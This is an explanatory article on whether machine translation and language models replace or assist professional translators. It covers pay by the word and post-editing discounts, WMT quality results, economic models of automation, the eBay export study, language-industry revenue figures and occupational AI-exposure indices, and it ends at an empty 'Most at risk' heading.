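# Machine translation and the livelihoods of professional translators: replacement or assistance

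## What translators do, how they are paid and where machines enter the work

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. The term covers dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL, and large language models, the general text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Professional translators have worked with such software for decades, and for about the last ten years it has been good enough to do much of the work clients pay them for.

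Some people in the trade say the software takes translators' work, while others say it takes the drudgery and leaves translators the parts that need judgement. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), freelancers, agencies, in-house departments and universities complained that buyers use the tools indiscriminately to cut costs and replace human work, even where the output is poor. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics comes close to the second view in *Interpreters and Translators*, its profile of the occupation, where it says that AI makes translators more efficient but that in most cases computers cannot yet match their work. Both views could be right, about different texts or about the same translator in different years.

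### The occupation and its markets

Translators work with written language, while interpreters render speech or signing live. The skills differ, though some people do both, and official statistics often count the two occupations together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, gives a combined figure of 73,900 US jobs for interpreters and translators in 2025, 28% of them self-employed. Combined figures make it harder to tell how text translation software affects translators' employment.

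Translators usually work into their native language and specialise in a field or two. Technical translation (manuals, patents, software menus) is repetitive and full of fixed terms, which suits machines. Legal and medical texts can be just as formulaic, but a wrong word in a contract or a dosage table may cost far more than the whole translation did. Marketing copy has to persuade, so a translator may depart a long way from the original. Audiovisual translators write subtitles and dubbing scripts that must fit the picture and the time available. Literary translators work on books, often with the author, and readers judge the translation as a piece of writing in its own right. Public bodies buy or produce translations of laws, court papers and notices to residents, and some keep their own translation departments. Localisation, which cuts across several of these markets, means adapting a whole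 product, including its text and graphics, so that it seems to come from the country where it is sold.

### From client to freelancer

Most language service companies, the agencies that sell translation and usually subcontract it, are small. Of the agencies that answered the ELIS Research survey, 88% had revenue under €5 million, though a few consolidated groups elsewhere in the market approach €1 billion. In a typical job, a manufacturer sends a manual to an agency. A project manager prepares the files, finds a freelancer for each language, often pays a second freelancer to revise the draft, and delivers the result. The agency earns the difference between the client's price and the freelancers' fees. A large agency may pass the job to a smaller one, which takes its own margin. Many freelancers also have direct clients, but when work is subcontracted, the translator may never speak to the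 person who needs the text.

Translators are usually paid by the word, normally counted in the source text because both sides can count it before work begins. (Subtitlers often charge by the minute of film, and revisers by the hour.) A translator's hourly earnings are then the rate per word multiplied by the words finished per hour. If a tool doubles a translator's speed, hourly earnings double as long as the rate stays the same, but if the buyer halves the rate, the translator earns the same per hour as before and the buyer pays half as much for the text.

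Long before machine translation was any good, agencies and translators argued over pay for work done with translation memory, a database of earlier human translations that offers a match when a sentence repeats or nearly repeats. Before assigning a job, the agency checks the document against the memory, which sorts the words into exact matches, partial ("fuzzy") matches and new text. The agency pays less for the first two. In an invented but typical case, a job of 10,000 words at 10 cents a word has 5,000 new words, 3,000 words in fuzzy matches paid at 60% of the full rate, and 2,000 in exact matches paid at 25%. The translator earns $500, $180 and $50 for these, a total of $730 instead of $1,000.

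When machine drafts became usable, agencies could price them with the grid they already had for translation-memory matches. They could treat every sentence without a match in the memory as if it had one, and offer a reduced rate for post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft. If the rate per word falls by a fraction *d*, the translator must work 1/(1 − *d*) times as fast to earn the same per hour, so a 40% cut requires 67% more words an hour.

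The analogy between the two discounts is also weaker than it looks. A memory match comes from a human translator, and its score shows in advance how far the new sentence differs from the one already translated. With a machine draft, nobody knows how much correction is needed until someone has read it against the source, and by then the price is usually fixed.

### One job done three ways

Suppose a drug company needs a 2,000-word patient leaflet in another language.

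A translator working from scratch on a medicine leaflet reads it, looks up the approved names of substances and side effects, and drafts sentence by sentence in software that shows the source beside any matches from stored translations. The translator then checks the draft against the source, and on careful jobs a second linguist revises the whole text. The translator chooses every word and must understand every sentence to do so. If an error remains, the agency is normally responsible to the client and expects the translator to correct it or give up part of the fee, though contracts vary considerably.

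In post-editing, the agency or the translator first runs the leaflet through an engine. The translator then compares each sentence of the draft with the source and decides whether to accept, repair or discard it. "Light" post-editing aims for a text that is accurate and understandable, while "full" post-editing aims for one that reads like a human translation. ELIS Research found that machine translation is now used in more than half of professional translation work. Translators commonly remain responsible for the final text but are paid a lower rate, since a machine wrote most of it. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared engines and groups of post-editors on specialised texts, and found that the translators among them tended to produce poorer final versions when they started from poorer drafts. Human assessors still saw a clear improvement over the raw output, though it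 barely showed in automatic scores.

How much a post-editor changes depends on the material. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports figures from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays translators to produce Wikipedia articles with AI. Translators changed 27% of the machine's text before publication, across 119 articles, ten language pairs and 1,068 hours of work. Three quarters of the corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. The association's founder, John Zimmerman, concluded that such texts cannot be published without review, but he thinks unreviewed output is often the right choice for internal documents and product lists.

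The remaining way to do the job is without a translator. Someone uploads the leaflet, perhaps with a glossary and a few instructions, and publishes what comes back. No translator reads the text, so none can take responsibility for it. Whoever publishes it bears the legal and commercial risk, while the practical risk falls on the reader, who may not know that a machine wrote it. Colliander reports that Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, found an AI translation that had turned the Greek letter μ (micro) into "milli", making the dose a thousand times too high. A legal translator found "le demandeur", the claimant in a lawsuit, rendered as "the requester". Both errors are simple to correct, but people can easily miss them when the surrounding text reads smoothly.

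### Phrase tables, neural networks, language models

Errors were easier to spot in the output of phrase-based systems, the standard until the mid-2010s. These systems cut a sentence into short runs of words, looked up likely translations in tables learned from large collections of human translations, and chose the combination that scored best. The resulting grammar was often visibly broken, which alerted readers to possible mistakes. Google put this technology on phones with its Translate app in 2010, giving free translation to many people who would never have hired a translator.

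Neural machine translation, which Google and others adopted from 2016, replaced the tables with a neural network that takes in the whole sentence and writes the translation word by word. Fluency improved sharply. A neural engine could still drop a "not" or mistranslate a term, but the resulting sentence was grammatical. Post-editing became reasonable for many more kinds of text.

Large language models reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022. They can read a whole document, follow a client's instructions on tone and terminology, and revise their own drafts. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a common test for systems entered by research groups and companies. For 2026, its organisers proposed to examine formal and informal address, glossaries, internet slang and files in web or software formats. A few years ago, most of these were left to translators. Dedicated translation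 engines are still in use, and Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander.

### How good translation is in 2026

The WMT tests include human translations among the entries, so they offer the best comparison of human and machine translation. In 2022 and 2023, when dedicated neural engines still dominated, the human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, when language models also competed, it came first in none of three, as Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, found when they re-examined the annotations. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the segments in those human translations contained an error. The organisers of the 2024 test, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, still judged in their subtitle that translation was "not solved yet". A year later,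 Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used their subtitle to call for an end to easy test sets.

In the harder 2026 test, human translators regained first place with translations made from scratch. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed the results from the released judgments, in which annotators marked minor and major errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Human post-editing ranked eighth, behind six machine systems, if every passage counts equally, and second if every document does. Counting by document gives far more weight to transcripts of spoken video, where machines do worst. Post-edited text had fewer marked errors per passage than translation from scratch (0.81 against 1.22) but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). The human lead is narrow and covers only a small part of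 the world's languages, since human versions existed for only six of the sixteen language pairs studied.

Text type made a large difference. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest systems in the test, scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. Human translation from scratch scored almost the same on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8), although in fewer languages. The machines scored lower on speech partly because they worked from an automatic transcript that contained mistakes, while the annotators judged the translation against the video.

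At least for the best systems, results now differ less between languages than the old division into well-resourced and poorly resourced languages would suggest. The gaps that Kanojia and colleagues report imply an average of about 82 for six strong systems translating from English into each of Armenian, Icelandic, Kazakh and Russian, and about 77 into Belarusian. The average into German was only 69, but the German sample was small and had a different mix, so these numbers are not a reliable ranking of languages.

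Newer models have appeared since. Tencent's technical report *Hy-MT3* (2026) from November gives scores out of 100 that two AI judges awarded:

| System | English and better-resourced languages | English and 64 lower-resource languages | WMT 2026 texts | Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh, Cantonese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 92.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 90.6 |
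| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 55.8 |

The gap between the top three rows and the last is probably real, and it means that a client who releases raw output from an older engine gets a much worse text than the best current systems would produce. The small differences at the top are less reliable, because one of the two judges, DeepSeek's model, also received the highest average of any system in the comparison. AI judges can also disagree with people about human work. The AI judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked human post-editing at the top of the WMT field and translation from scratch around thirteenth, perhaps because it penalised translators for departing from the structure of the source.

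Automatic checks also make cruder mistakes. Kanojia and colleagues used quality-scoring software to choose the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. In about 145 cases it chose one in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) examines what strong models still get wrong, using 3,456 examples that contributors wrote to be hard. It includes an example only if nearly all the models on the platform failed it, so the scores don't measure how well models translate ordinary texts. On a text-only selection, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed roughly 40% and Google Translate 1 to 4%. One English sentence describes two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record, which implies they are men, but Google Translate, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word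 for a female nurse.

When Zouhar and colleagues told the language models in advance what to watch for, the models' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, but it reached only 13% when the models had to work out the pitfalls themselves. The title of the findings from WMT's 2026 terminology test, listed in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, suggests a similar conclusion, that finding the terms is harder than using them. Clients pay post-editors in large part to notice such problems, but people miss some too. Bilingual annotators gave Gemini's translations of the hard examples 77 out of 100 at first, and 68 once they had read what to look for.

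## When a translation tool replaces labour and when it raises demand for it

A better translation engine can reduce or increase translators' work, depending on which tasks it takes over and how much more text clients have translated once the price falls. Economists usually start by dividing a job into tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks that firms assign to people or machines, and distinguish three effects of new technology on the demand for labour.

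Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task that people used to do. An agency that uses an engine for the first draft needs fewer hours of a translator's time for the same text. The productivity effect raises demand for labour. Translation gets cheaper, so clients buy more of it, and each extra text still needs people for whatever the engine can't do. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Two examples are post-editing and grading the output of language models for the companies that build them.

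In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, while automation can raise or lower it. They applied the model to US industries and found that employment had grown more slowly over three decades because automation had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks had added less to the demand for labour and productivity had grown more slowly. Their data predate large language models and cover whole industries, so they are at best a loose guide to translation.

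Translation has gained new tasks. *The 2026 Nimdzi 100* (2026), Nimdzi Insights' annual survey and ranking of language companies, lists data and AI services among the strongest growth areas of 2025. Prompt engineering, the writing and refining of instructions for language models, is also in high demand, though only 16.2% of the surveyed companies offer it. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model counts all this new work as demand for labour, whoever does it, but it need not go to the people who lost the old work. The surveyed companies want computational linguists and prompt engineers while they cut in-house linguists, and gig-economy firms such as Uber compete with them for the data work.

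### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that it matters which tasks a machine takes over as well as how many. In their model, each worker can do every task up to a level of difficulty set by their expertise, and none above it. A job combines easy and hard tasks, and everyone in the job must do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

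If machines do the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify for it, and those who do produce more and earn more. If machines do the hardest tasks, people with less training can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two US office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks still did the counting and shelving after computers took over their record-keeping and price calculations. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

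The pattern held more widely across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the rarity and specialisation of the words in official task descriptions, and compared the descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay tended to fall relative to other occupations and employment tended to rise. The reverse tended to happen in occupations that lost inexpert tasks. The number of tasks mattered separately, since occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. These changes came before language models could write a usable paragraph, but the argument does not depend on the kind of machine.

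It is hard to decide which part of a translator's job requires expertise. Looking up approved terms and retyping standard clauses are easy for anyone with the training. If an engine handles these tasks and leaves the ambiguous sentences to translators, there should be fewer translators on better pay. But engines now also write fluent, idiomatic prose well, a skill that takes people years to acquire. If translators are left only with correcting occasional errors, a bilingual student may be able to do the work, and the rate will fall towards what that student would accept.

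Machine translation may be replacing some translators while raising demand for others. Nimdzi Insights reports that experienced specialists who audit output and manage AI workflows command higher premiums, while translators confined to basic post-editing face falling rates. It also warns that AI is taking over the entry-level jobs in which young translators used to learn. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues more generally that one technology can raise the barriers to some occupations while opening others to more people.

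Two of the model's assumptions fit translation badly. In the model, someone who lacks the expertise for a job produces nothing. But an underqualified post-editor produces a text that reads well, and a client who doesn't know the language can't spot its errors. Even the bilingual annotators in Zouhar and colleagues' study overrated machine translations until they knew what to look for. So even when checking is hard, pay can fall as it would if checking were easy.

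Autor and Thompson also assume that the job stays in one piece because splitting it would cost too much, but agencies routinely split translation jobs. They can give the draft to an engine, most of the checking to a low-paid post-editor and a few difficult passages to a specialist, or they can leave people out entirely.

Autor and Thompson's predictions about employment also assume that the price elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that a one percent fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than one percent. They acknowledge another plausible explanation for the shrinking number of accounting clerks, which is that faster clerks ran out of accounts to keep. Translators could run out of text in the same way.

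### Hourly pay and hours of work

A translator's income depends on hourly pay, which is the rate per word times the words finished per hour, and on how many hours of work there are:

human hours = total words × share of words a human handles ÷ words per hour

In an illustrative case, a translator who charges €0.10 a word and finishes 300 words an hour earns €30 an hour. Post-editing raises the speed to 480 words an hour, but the agency pays €0.05 a word for it, so the translator earns €24 an hour. The rate would have to be €0.0625 a word to bring earnings back to €30, so a 60% gain in speed makes up for a discount of at most 37.5%.

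A 60% gain is a generous assumption. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments with AI in many kinds of work and found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. Gains in translation itself vary with the text and the engine. With a 25% gain, the translator in the example would need €0.08 a word to earn €30 an hour.

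Now suppose that the client's price halves as well. How many hours of human work remain depends on how much more text clients order. If the elasticity is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of words by 2 to the power of the elasticity. That is 1.41 times as many words at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.83 times as many at 1.5. Dividing by the 1.6-fold gain in speed gives the change in hours:

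| Elasticity | Share of words a human handles | Total words | Human hours | Total paid to translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | +41% | −12% | −29% |
| 0.68 | 100% | +60% | no change | −20% |
| 1.0 | 100% | +100% | +25% | no change |
| 1.5 | 100% | +183% | +77% | +41% |
| 1.5 | 40% | +183% | −29% | −43% |
| 2.0 | 40% | +300% | no change | −20% |

If humans handle every text, total hours of work stay the same at a price elasticity of demand of about 0.68, which doesn't seem high. Keeping translators' combined income the same requires an elasticity of 1.0, because each hour now pays €24 instead of €30. If clients send out 60% of the text unchecked, hours fall by 29% even at an elasticity of 1.5. At that elasticity, humans must handle at least 57% of the words to keep hours from falling.

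The example also favours translators by assuming that the client's price halves along with the translator's rate. An agency has other costs. Suppose it charges the client €0.18 a word and pays the translator €0.10, then cuts the translator's rate to €0.05 and passes the whole saving on to the client. The client now pays €0.13, only 28% less. At an elasticity of 1.5, volume rises by 63%, and hours of human work rise by 2% instead of 77%. If the agency keeps the saving, volume doesn't rise and hours fall by 37.5%.

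Clients are pushing hard for lower prices. Nimdzi Insights reports that some expect AI to cut their costs by up to 75%, while companies describe threefold gains in productivity. With these extreme figures, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 0.79 for total hours of work to stay the same, assuming people still handle all the translations. If translators' rates also fell by 75%, they would earn a quarter less per hour even if they worked three times as fast.

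Some companies are moving away from paying by the word. Hourly rates were the most common new pricing model that Nimdzi Insights' respondents introduced in 2025, at 56.5%, although many clients' purchasing departments still ask for a price per word so that they can compare suppliers. An hourly rate protects translators from discounts that exceed the time saved, but not from clients ordering fewer hours.

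### Exports on eBay

The best evidence that demand responds to better translation comes from online trade. In 2014, eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own phrase-based system. When a shopper in Mexico typed a search in Spanish, the new system translated it into English, looked for matching US listings and showed their titles in Spanish. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) compared US exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America with those to countries where eBay hadn't made the change.

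The number of items that US sellers exported to Latin America rose by 17.5% over six months and 20.9% over twelve, relative to the other countries. The value of the exports rose less, by 13.1% and 17.0%, because average prices fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared eBay's sales with overall US exports to the same Latin American countries, in case the new system had only diverted goods from elsewhere, and found increases of 11.8% and 13.3%. The journal version of the paper, also called *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), puts the increase at 10.9%.

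The improvement in translation behind these figures was modest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that language experts accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations of common searches, compared with 84.4% of Bing's. Dizikes reports in *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, an MIT News article on the study, that acceptance of translated item titles rose from 82% to 90%.

Exports grew most where language had probably been the greatest obstacle. Antiques and clothes gained more than phones and books, which have standard product codes, and listings with long titles gained more than those with short ones. Inexperienced buyers responded more than experienced ones. Exports of items under $10 rose by 19.3%, compared with about 13.5% for items over $50.

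So language barriers hold back a good deal of trade, and even fairly crude machine translation can lower them. But the study can't be used to estimate the elasticity in the example, because shoppers paid nothing for translation before or after the change. Translation quality improved, and sales of goods grew. The new system also didn't take work from translators, since it replaced an older machine translation system. eBay had language experts post-edit some output, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't measure how much work that created.

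The result for cheap goods is a reason to doubt that extra demand will reach translators. No seller would pay a person to translate the title of a $10 item, so those additional sales depended on translation that cost almost nothing. Translators might still benefit indirectly. A seller who finds customers in Mexico may later want a person to write a contract, a safety manual or an advertisement in Spanish, but the study didn't examine whether this happened. Brynjolfsson told Dizikes that eBay was an unusually simple case, because the company had to change little else to benefit, and cautioned against generalising from it.

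### Trillions of words

In 2012, when Google's translation system was still phrase-based, the company's *Breaking down the language barrier* estimated that the system translated roughly as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year. If so, professionals already produced fewer than one in 300 of the words translated by the two combined. The post predicted that translation experts would become "more crucial than ever", because people would use their own languages more and hold more conversations across borders.

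It is harder to tell how fast the volume has grown since. *Ten years of Google Translate* (Turovsky, 2016) put it at more than 100 billion words a day, shortly before Google moved to neural networks. Google's figure two years later was 143 billion (Android Police, *Google Translate processes 143 billion words every day*, 2018). But *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) gives a current total of a trillion words a month across Translate, Search and Google's camera and screen tools, which is only some 33 billion a day.

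Google probably changed what it counts, since use is unlikely to have fallen by three quarters. Slator's *Google Translation Machine Translation Volumes Among Topics at Google IO Conference* reports that people used Google Translate on 20 billion web pages in April 2021. At only 100 words a page, that would be two trillion words in a month, so the 2026 total probably leaves out pages that people translate whole in a browser. It also excludes translations by ChatGPT and similar services. These figures show that the volume is enormous, but they don't establish much else.

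Counts of machine-translated text include a lot that no one would have paid to translate. The phrase people most often enter into Google Translate is "thank you", according to Yao. For many years, free machine translation and paid human translation seem to have grown together. Nimdzi Insights estimates that the language industry's revenue rose from $50.0 billion in 2018 to $71.7 billion in 2024, a period when Google alone was translating more text in a week than professional translators did in a year.

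That makes a reasonable case for the optimists, at least up to 2024. It doesn't prove that machine translation caused the growth, since trade, streaming video and software were also expanding. Revenue is also a poor measure of translators' work. Nimdzi Insights includes interpreting and technology in its figures, doesn't adjust for inflation, and counts company income from both people and software.

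### Where the extra text goes

The optimistic argument is that companies will translate far more once translation is cheap, and that enough of the additional text will need human attention to make up for the time saved on each page. The first half of this argument has good support. Nimdzi Insights reports that businesses can now afford to translate large amounts of material they previously left untranslated, and that the volume of content has exploded.

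Yet the same report says order volumes fell by more in 2025 than in 2024. Revenue grew by only 1.2%, to $72.6 billion, and demand for post-editing dropped after growing more than demand for any other service in 2024. If companies are translating more while agencies receive fewer orders, much of the new text must be bypassing the agencies. The fall in post-editing orders also suggests that translators aren't simply moving from translation to post-editing.

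The research company Slator counts the market more narrowly. Its *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market*, the notes to a 2026 podcast, reports that the market shrank by 2.7% in 2025 to $30.85 billion. Revenue at traditional agencies fell by 5.1%, while technology providers grew by nearly 20%. For 2023, Nimdzi Insights reports industry growth of 5%, while Slator's *How Big Is the Translation Industry* reports a contraction of about 3%. This disagreement makes it difficult to tell when the market began to weaken, but both firms' figures for 2025 are weak.

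Colliander, citing the BBC, puts direct sales of machine translation at about $1.4 billion in 2025, excluding general AI subscriptions. That is around 2% of Nimdzi Insights' figure for the whole industry. When a client stops paying a translator and uses an engine instead, most of the money leaves the translation market.

Nimdzi Insights also blames the weak year on frozen public budgets in the United States, tariffs and turmoil in the video games industry. It reports that some clients who had dropped translators came back after embarrassing errors in raw AI output. Nimdzi Insights advises language companies and drew partly on interviews with their leaders, who have a strong incentive to stress such cases, but the cases show that the share of text people handle can rise as well as fall. John Zimmerman, whose association has used AI to translate more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles, told the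 BBC that the temptation now is to leave people out. Colliander quotes him as saying that machine output has become good enough to make this a serious option across the industry.

Neither Nimdzi Insights nor Slator estimates the price elasticity of demand for professional translation, and a single figure would hide differences between kinds of text. Clients most need a human to take responsibility for the translation of medicine leaflets, contracts and regulatory filings. But a company translates these because the law or a deal requires it, and won't order twice as many leaflets because the price has halved. Demand for translations of product reviews, help pages and old internal documents probably responds much more to price, but clients are also readiest to publish these unchecked. The 77% rise in hours in the example requires high elasticity and full human involvement in the same texts,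 and most kinds of text seem to have only one of the two.

A fall in the share of words translated by people isn't always bad for translators. If a company keeps sending its contracts to a translator and adds a million words of machine-translated reviews, the human share falls sharply, but the translator has lost no work. Translators lose work when clients move existing jobs to the machine, or when working faster means they need fewer hours for the same contracts. The hours of work available to them depend on how many words people still handle and how fast they handle them.

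Machine translation can raise demand for translators only if there are texts that clients order more of when the price falls but still want a person to check before publication. Safety training may be an example. A manufacturer that could previously afford it in three languages might now order it in twelve, and would probably still want someone to check instructions such as how to shut off the gas.

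## Occupational forecasts and what they said about translators and interpreters

Whether machines raise or lower the demand for translators depends partly on which of their tasks the machines can do. Since 2013, researchers have tried to work this out for every occupation, and they have ranked translators and interpreters anywhere from below average to the very top. Most of these rankings measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, regardless of the effect on jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts employment itself, and it continues to project growth for translators and interpreters.

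### Below average, then 78th

In 2013, when Google Translate still used phrase tables, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated the probability that computers could take over each US occupation. Experts labelled the occupations they felt most confident about, and a statistical classifier estimated the probability for the others (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, *GPTs are GPTs*, 2023). Interpreters and translators got 38%, according to AI Job Watch, a website that collects such scores. The average was 50% and the median 59% across the 681 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues could match, so translation and interpreting looked safer than most occupations.

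Ten years later, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, started from human abilities. For an earlier index they had taken ten uses of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents rated how closely each use was related to each ability. After ChatGPT appeared, Felten and his co-authors kept the ratings for language modelling and set the weight of the other nine uses to zero. An occupation's score is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

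exposure = sum of (relatedness × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

Prevalence and importance describe how much the occupation relies on each ability. They come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks jobs down into abilities, activities and tasks.

Translators and interpreters scored 1.352 and came 78th out of more than 700 occupations, one place above real estate brokers. Telemarketers came first with 1.926. The translators' rank is strangely low for people who work only with language. Translation was one of the nine uses given a weight of zero, but that probably made little difference, since the new scores correlated at 0.98 with the old ones. The likelier reason is that the index measures the abilities a job requires. Lawyers, who came 50th, need to read and write well, as translators do. The index doesn't capture that a language model can produce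 everything a translator delivers but only part of what a lawyer does.

### The 50% test

Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, looked at tasks instead. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, belonging to 1,016 occupations, along with some 2,000 more general "detailed work activities" that several occupations can share. Human raters and GPT-4 then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, without loss of quality. The raters had to picture a worker of average skill using OpenAI's most powerful model, which at the time could handle about 2,000 words of text and knew nothing about the past year. They chose between these labels:

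- **E0:** the model doesn't halve the time, or it makes the result worse.
- **E1:** the model halves the time through a chat window alone.
- **E2:** the model would halve the time only with extra software built around it.

(A separate label covered image tools, but Eloundou and her co-authors merged it with E2 in the analysis.) They turned the labels into three scores for each occupation:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

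β = share labelled E1 + half the share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Alpha is the lower bound, zeta is the upper bound, and beta is a compromise that gives less weight to tasks that require software not yet built.

O*NET lists 17 tasks for interpreters and translators, and some are easy to label. Reading documents such as legal papers or news reports and rewriting them in another language is E1, because the rubric gives translating text between languages as an example. Checking that technical terms are accurate and stay consistent through revisions is also E1 for a short leaflet, since the model can edit a text to a specification. For a 300-page manual with the client's own term list, the same task is E2, because the model needs software to get through the manual and search the list. "Travel with or guide tourists who speak another language" is E0, since a person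 has to be present.

Interpreting is harder to label. The O*NET task covers simultaneous and consecutive interpreting, aloud or in sign language. Under the rubric, anything that needs a high degree of human interaction is E0, and the model of early 2023 could only read and write. But the raters could assume a microphone and speakers, so a rater who imagined speech software built around the model might choose E2. For sign language, only E0 makes sense, because even the image tools raters could imagine couldn't process video.

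The human raters gave interpreters and translators an alpha of 76.5%, the highest of any occupation. Their beta of 82.4% ranked third, just behind survey researchers and writers. GPT-4's ratings differed somewhat, and none of the top-five lists based on them included interpreters and translators.

The percentages fit the list of 17 tasks exactly, since 13 out of 17 is 76.5% and 14 out of 17 is 82.4%. If the raters used the same list and gave each task one label, they marked 13 tasks E1, two E2 and two E0, which makes the upper bound 88%. Two E0 labels seems too few. A text-only chatbot offers little help with four of the listed tasks (keeping clients' information confidential, guiding tourists, listening to a speaker and interpreting live), so at least two of these must have counted as exposed.

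The 76.5% figure is the share of tasks (13 of 17) for which raters estimated that the model could at least halve the time needed, not the share of work that would disappear. If all 17 tasks took equally long and the model exactly halved the time for those 13, the whole job would take 38% less time. The real saving could be larger or smaller, since 50% is only the threshold and the tasks don't take equally long. Eloundou and colleagues set the threshold so high partly because they expected actual savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

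### Two hundred thousand conversations

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used records of what people did with a chatbot instead of raters' guesses. The researchers, all at Microsoft, took about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, and another 100,000 in which users clicked thumbs up or down. They used GPT-4o to compare each conversation with 332 general work activities from O*NET. It labelled the user's goal separately from what the chatbot did, because someone who asks for help with a faulty printer is fixing a printer, while the chatbot is giving technical advice.

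The score for each occupation combines three measures. *Coverage* is the share of the occupation's activities that each make up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. *Completion* is the share of conversations in which a language model rated Copilot as having finished the task. *Scope* is the share in which Copilot showed it could help with, or do, at least a moderate part of the activity. For each activity, Tomlinson and colleagues multiplied the three measures and weighted the result by the activity's importance to the occupation, then added up the results. They calculated one score for users' goals and another for Copilot's actions, and averaged the two.

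Interpreters and translators ranked first among 785 occupations, with a final score of 0.49. Their coverage was 0.98, their completion 0.88 and their scope 0.57. Historians followed with a final score of 0.46 and writers with 0.45.

The score of 0.49 doesn't mean that AI can do half of a translator's job. The users weren't necessarily translators, or even at work, and the activities are so general that a tourist's question about a Spanish menu may count towards the same one as a court interpreter's work. An activity also counts as fully covered whether it makes up 0.05% or 5% of conversations. The first-place ranking is more meaningful than the score, because Tomlinson and colleagues found that a different cut-off changes the scores a lot but hardly changes the order of occupations.

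The labels are also noisy. GPT-4o and human annotators scored about 0.40 for agreement on which activities a conversation involved, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators scored about 0.51 with each other. Agreement on scope was weaker.

According to Tomlinson and colleagues, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, combined surveys of workers with AI predictions for its 2025 index. Singulariki's *Translators, Interpreters and Other Linguists*, a web page that republishes the results, gives an average score of 0.59 out of 1 across six tasks. That is higher than about 97% of the 427 occupations the site ranks, and it puts the typical task in the second-highest of six bands. Singulariki reports that the score was unchanged from the ILO's 2023 index, although language models had improved greatly in between.

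| Index | What the number measures | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Probability that computers could take over the occupation | 38% | Below average |
| Felten and colleagues, 2023 | How closely its abilities relate to language modelling | 1.352 | 78th |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 (α) | Share of tasks that a chatbot alone could halve in time | 76.5% | 1st |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 (β) | The same, plus half the tasks that need extra software | 82.4% | 3rd |
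| Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025 | Overlap with successful chatbot use in 2024 | 0.49 | 1st |
| ILO, 2025 | Average exposure of its tasks | 0.59 | Above about 97% |

The scores are in different units, so the rise from 38% to 76.5% does not measure technical progress. The change in rank is more informative. Translators moved to the top of the ranking once researchers scored, task by task, what language models can do with text.

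### "Most at risk"

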